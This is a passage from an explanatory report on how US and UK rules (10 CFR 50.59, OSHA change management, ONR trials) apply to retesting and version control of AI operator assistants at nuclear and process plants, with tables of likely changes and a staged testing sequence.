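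For US reactors, 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes need the NRC's prior approval. It covers changes to the plant and its procedures as described in the final safety analysis report, the main safety document behind the licence. Owners first check whether a change could adversely affect a function described in the report. If it could, they evaluate the change against eight criteria. These include whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, and whether it would make a different type of accident possible. If any criterion is met, or if the plant's technical specifications have to change, the owner needs a licence amendment. The NRC is rewriting its rules, which could change this test.

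An update to a tool that searches maintenance records should pass the screening easily. The outcome is less clear if operators use the assistant to carry out an action that the safety report relies on, because the owner would then have to judge whether the new model makes a failure more likely. That is very difficult to judge without test results for both versions.

The table applies the two rules to some likely changes. Neither rule mentions AI assistants, so the entries are inference.

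| Change | Under OSHA's rule | Under 10 CFR 50.59 | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the language model | Treat as a change if operators use the assistant for the process | Screen | The full set of tests |
| The vendor alters the search software or the model's standing instructions | The same | Screen | The full set, unless the effect is clearly limited |
| The owner revises a procedure | Manage the revision as a change | Screen if the safety report describes the procedure | Every question that uses the procedure, and a sample of others |
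| A technician fits an identical level sensor | Replacement in kind | Normally maintenance, not a change | Check that the assistant still reads the right instrument |

There is some disagreement about how much to retest after a change. NCC Group expects the model to be completely revalidated after any change to its training data or process. ONR's trial concluded that not every change requires this, and that owners should decide in advance how they will judge a change's impact. The two positions are compatible if owners apply the first to the model and the second to the software around it. Engineers can often trace the effect of a change to fixed software, but they have no reliable way to do so for a new model.

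A revised procedure can immediately make the assistant's answers wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers should replace the old revision at once and ask the assistant about the limits and steps that changed, in case the model repeats the old ones from memory.

### Putting a new version into service

If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to replace it without anyone at the plant noticing. The contract should therefore freeze the version, require notice before the supplier withdraws it, and give the owner time to test the replacement. ONR notes that vendors may have intellectual property concerns about supplying evidence on their models and data, so access to that evidence is best agreed before buying.

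If a model runs on the plant's own server, the owner can leave it unchanged for as long as they like, which keeps the test results valid for longer. The assistant still needs retesting from time to time, because the software around the model will need security fixes and the plant itself changes. One example from ONR's earlier trial, in 2023, is that motors age and so alter the data an AI system receives.

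No rule prescribes a sequence of tests for an operator assistant. The following one would put the cheapest and safest tests first.

| Stage | What happens | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The assistant answers questions about past alarms | How operators would use the answers |
| Simulator | Crews use the assistant in simulated upsets, some with wrong advice | How it copes with faults that nobody simulated |
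| Shadow running | The assistant works on live data, but only engineers see its answers | Its effect on operators, or its performance in rare events |
| Limited use | Operators use it for alarms that carry no safety credit | Its performance on the most important alarms |

ONR suggests starting with stricter controls, which the owner can relax once experience shows that some are unnecessary. Experience with one use does not automatically carry over to another, so an assistant that has worked well on pump alarms for a year needs a fresh assessment before it covers the separator.

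The owner should also decide beforehand which events would take the assistant out of service. Good triggers would be a wrong answer about an alarm that counts as a protection layer, or an unannounced change of model. The owner can go back to the previous version once tests show that it works with the current procedures and instruments. Until then, the crew should run the plant without the assistant.
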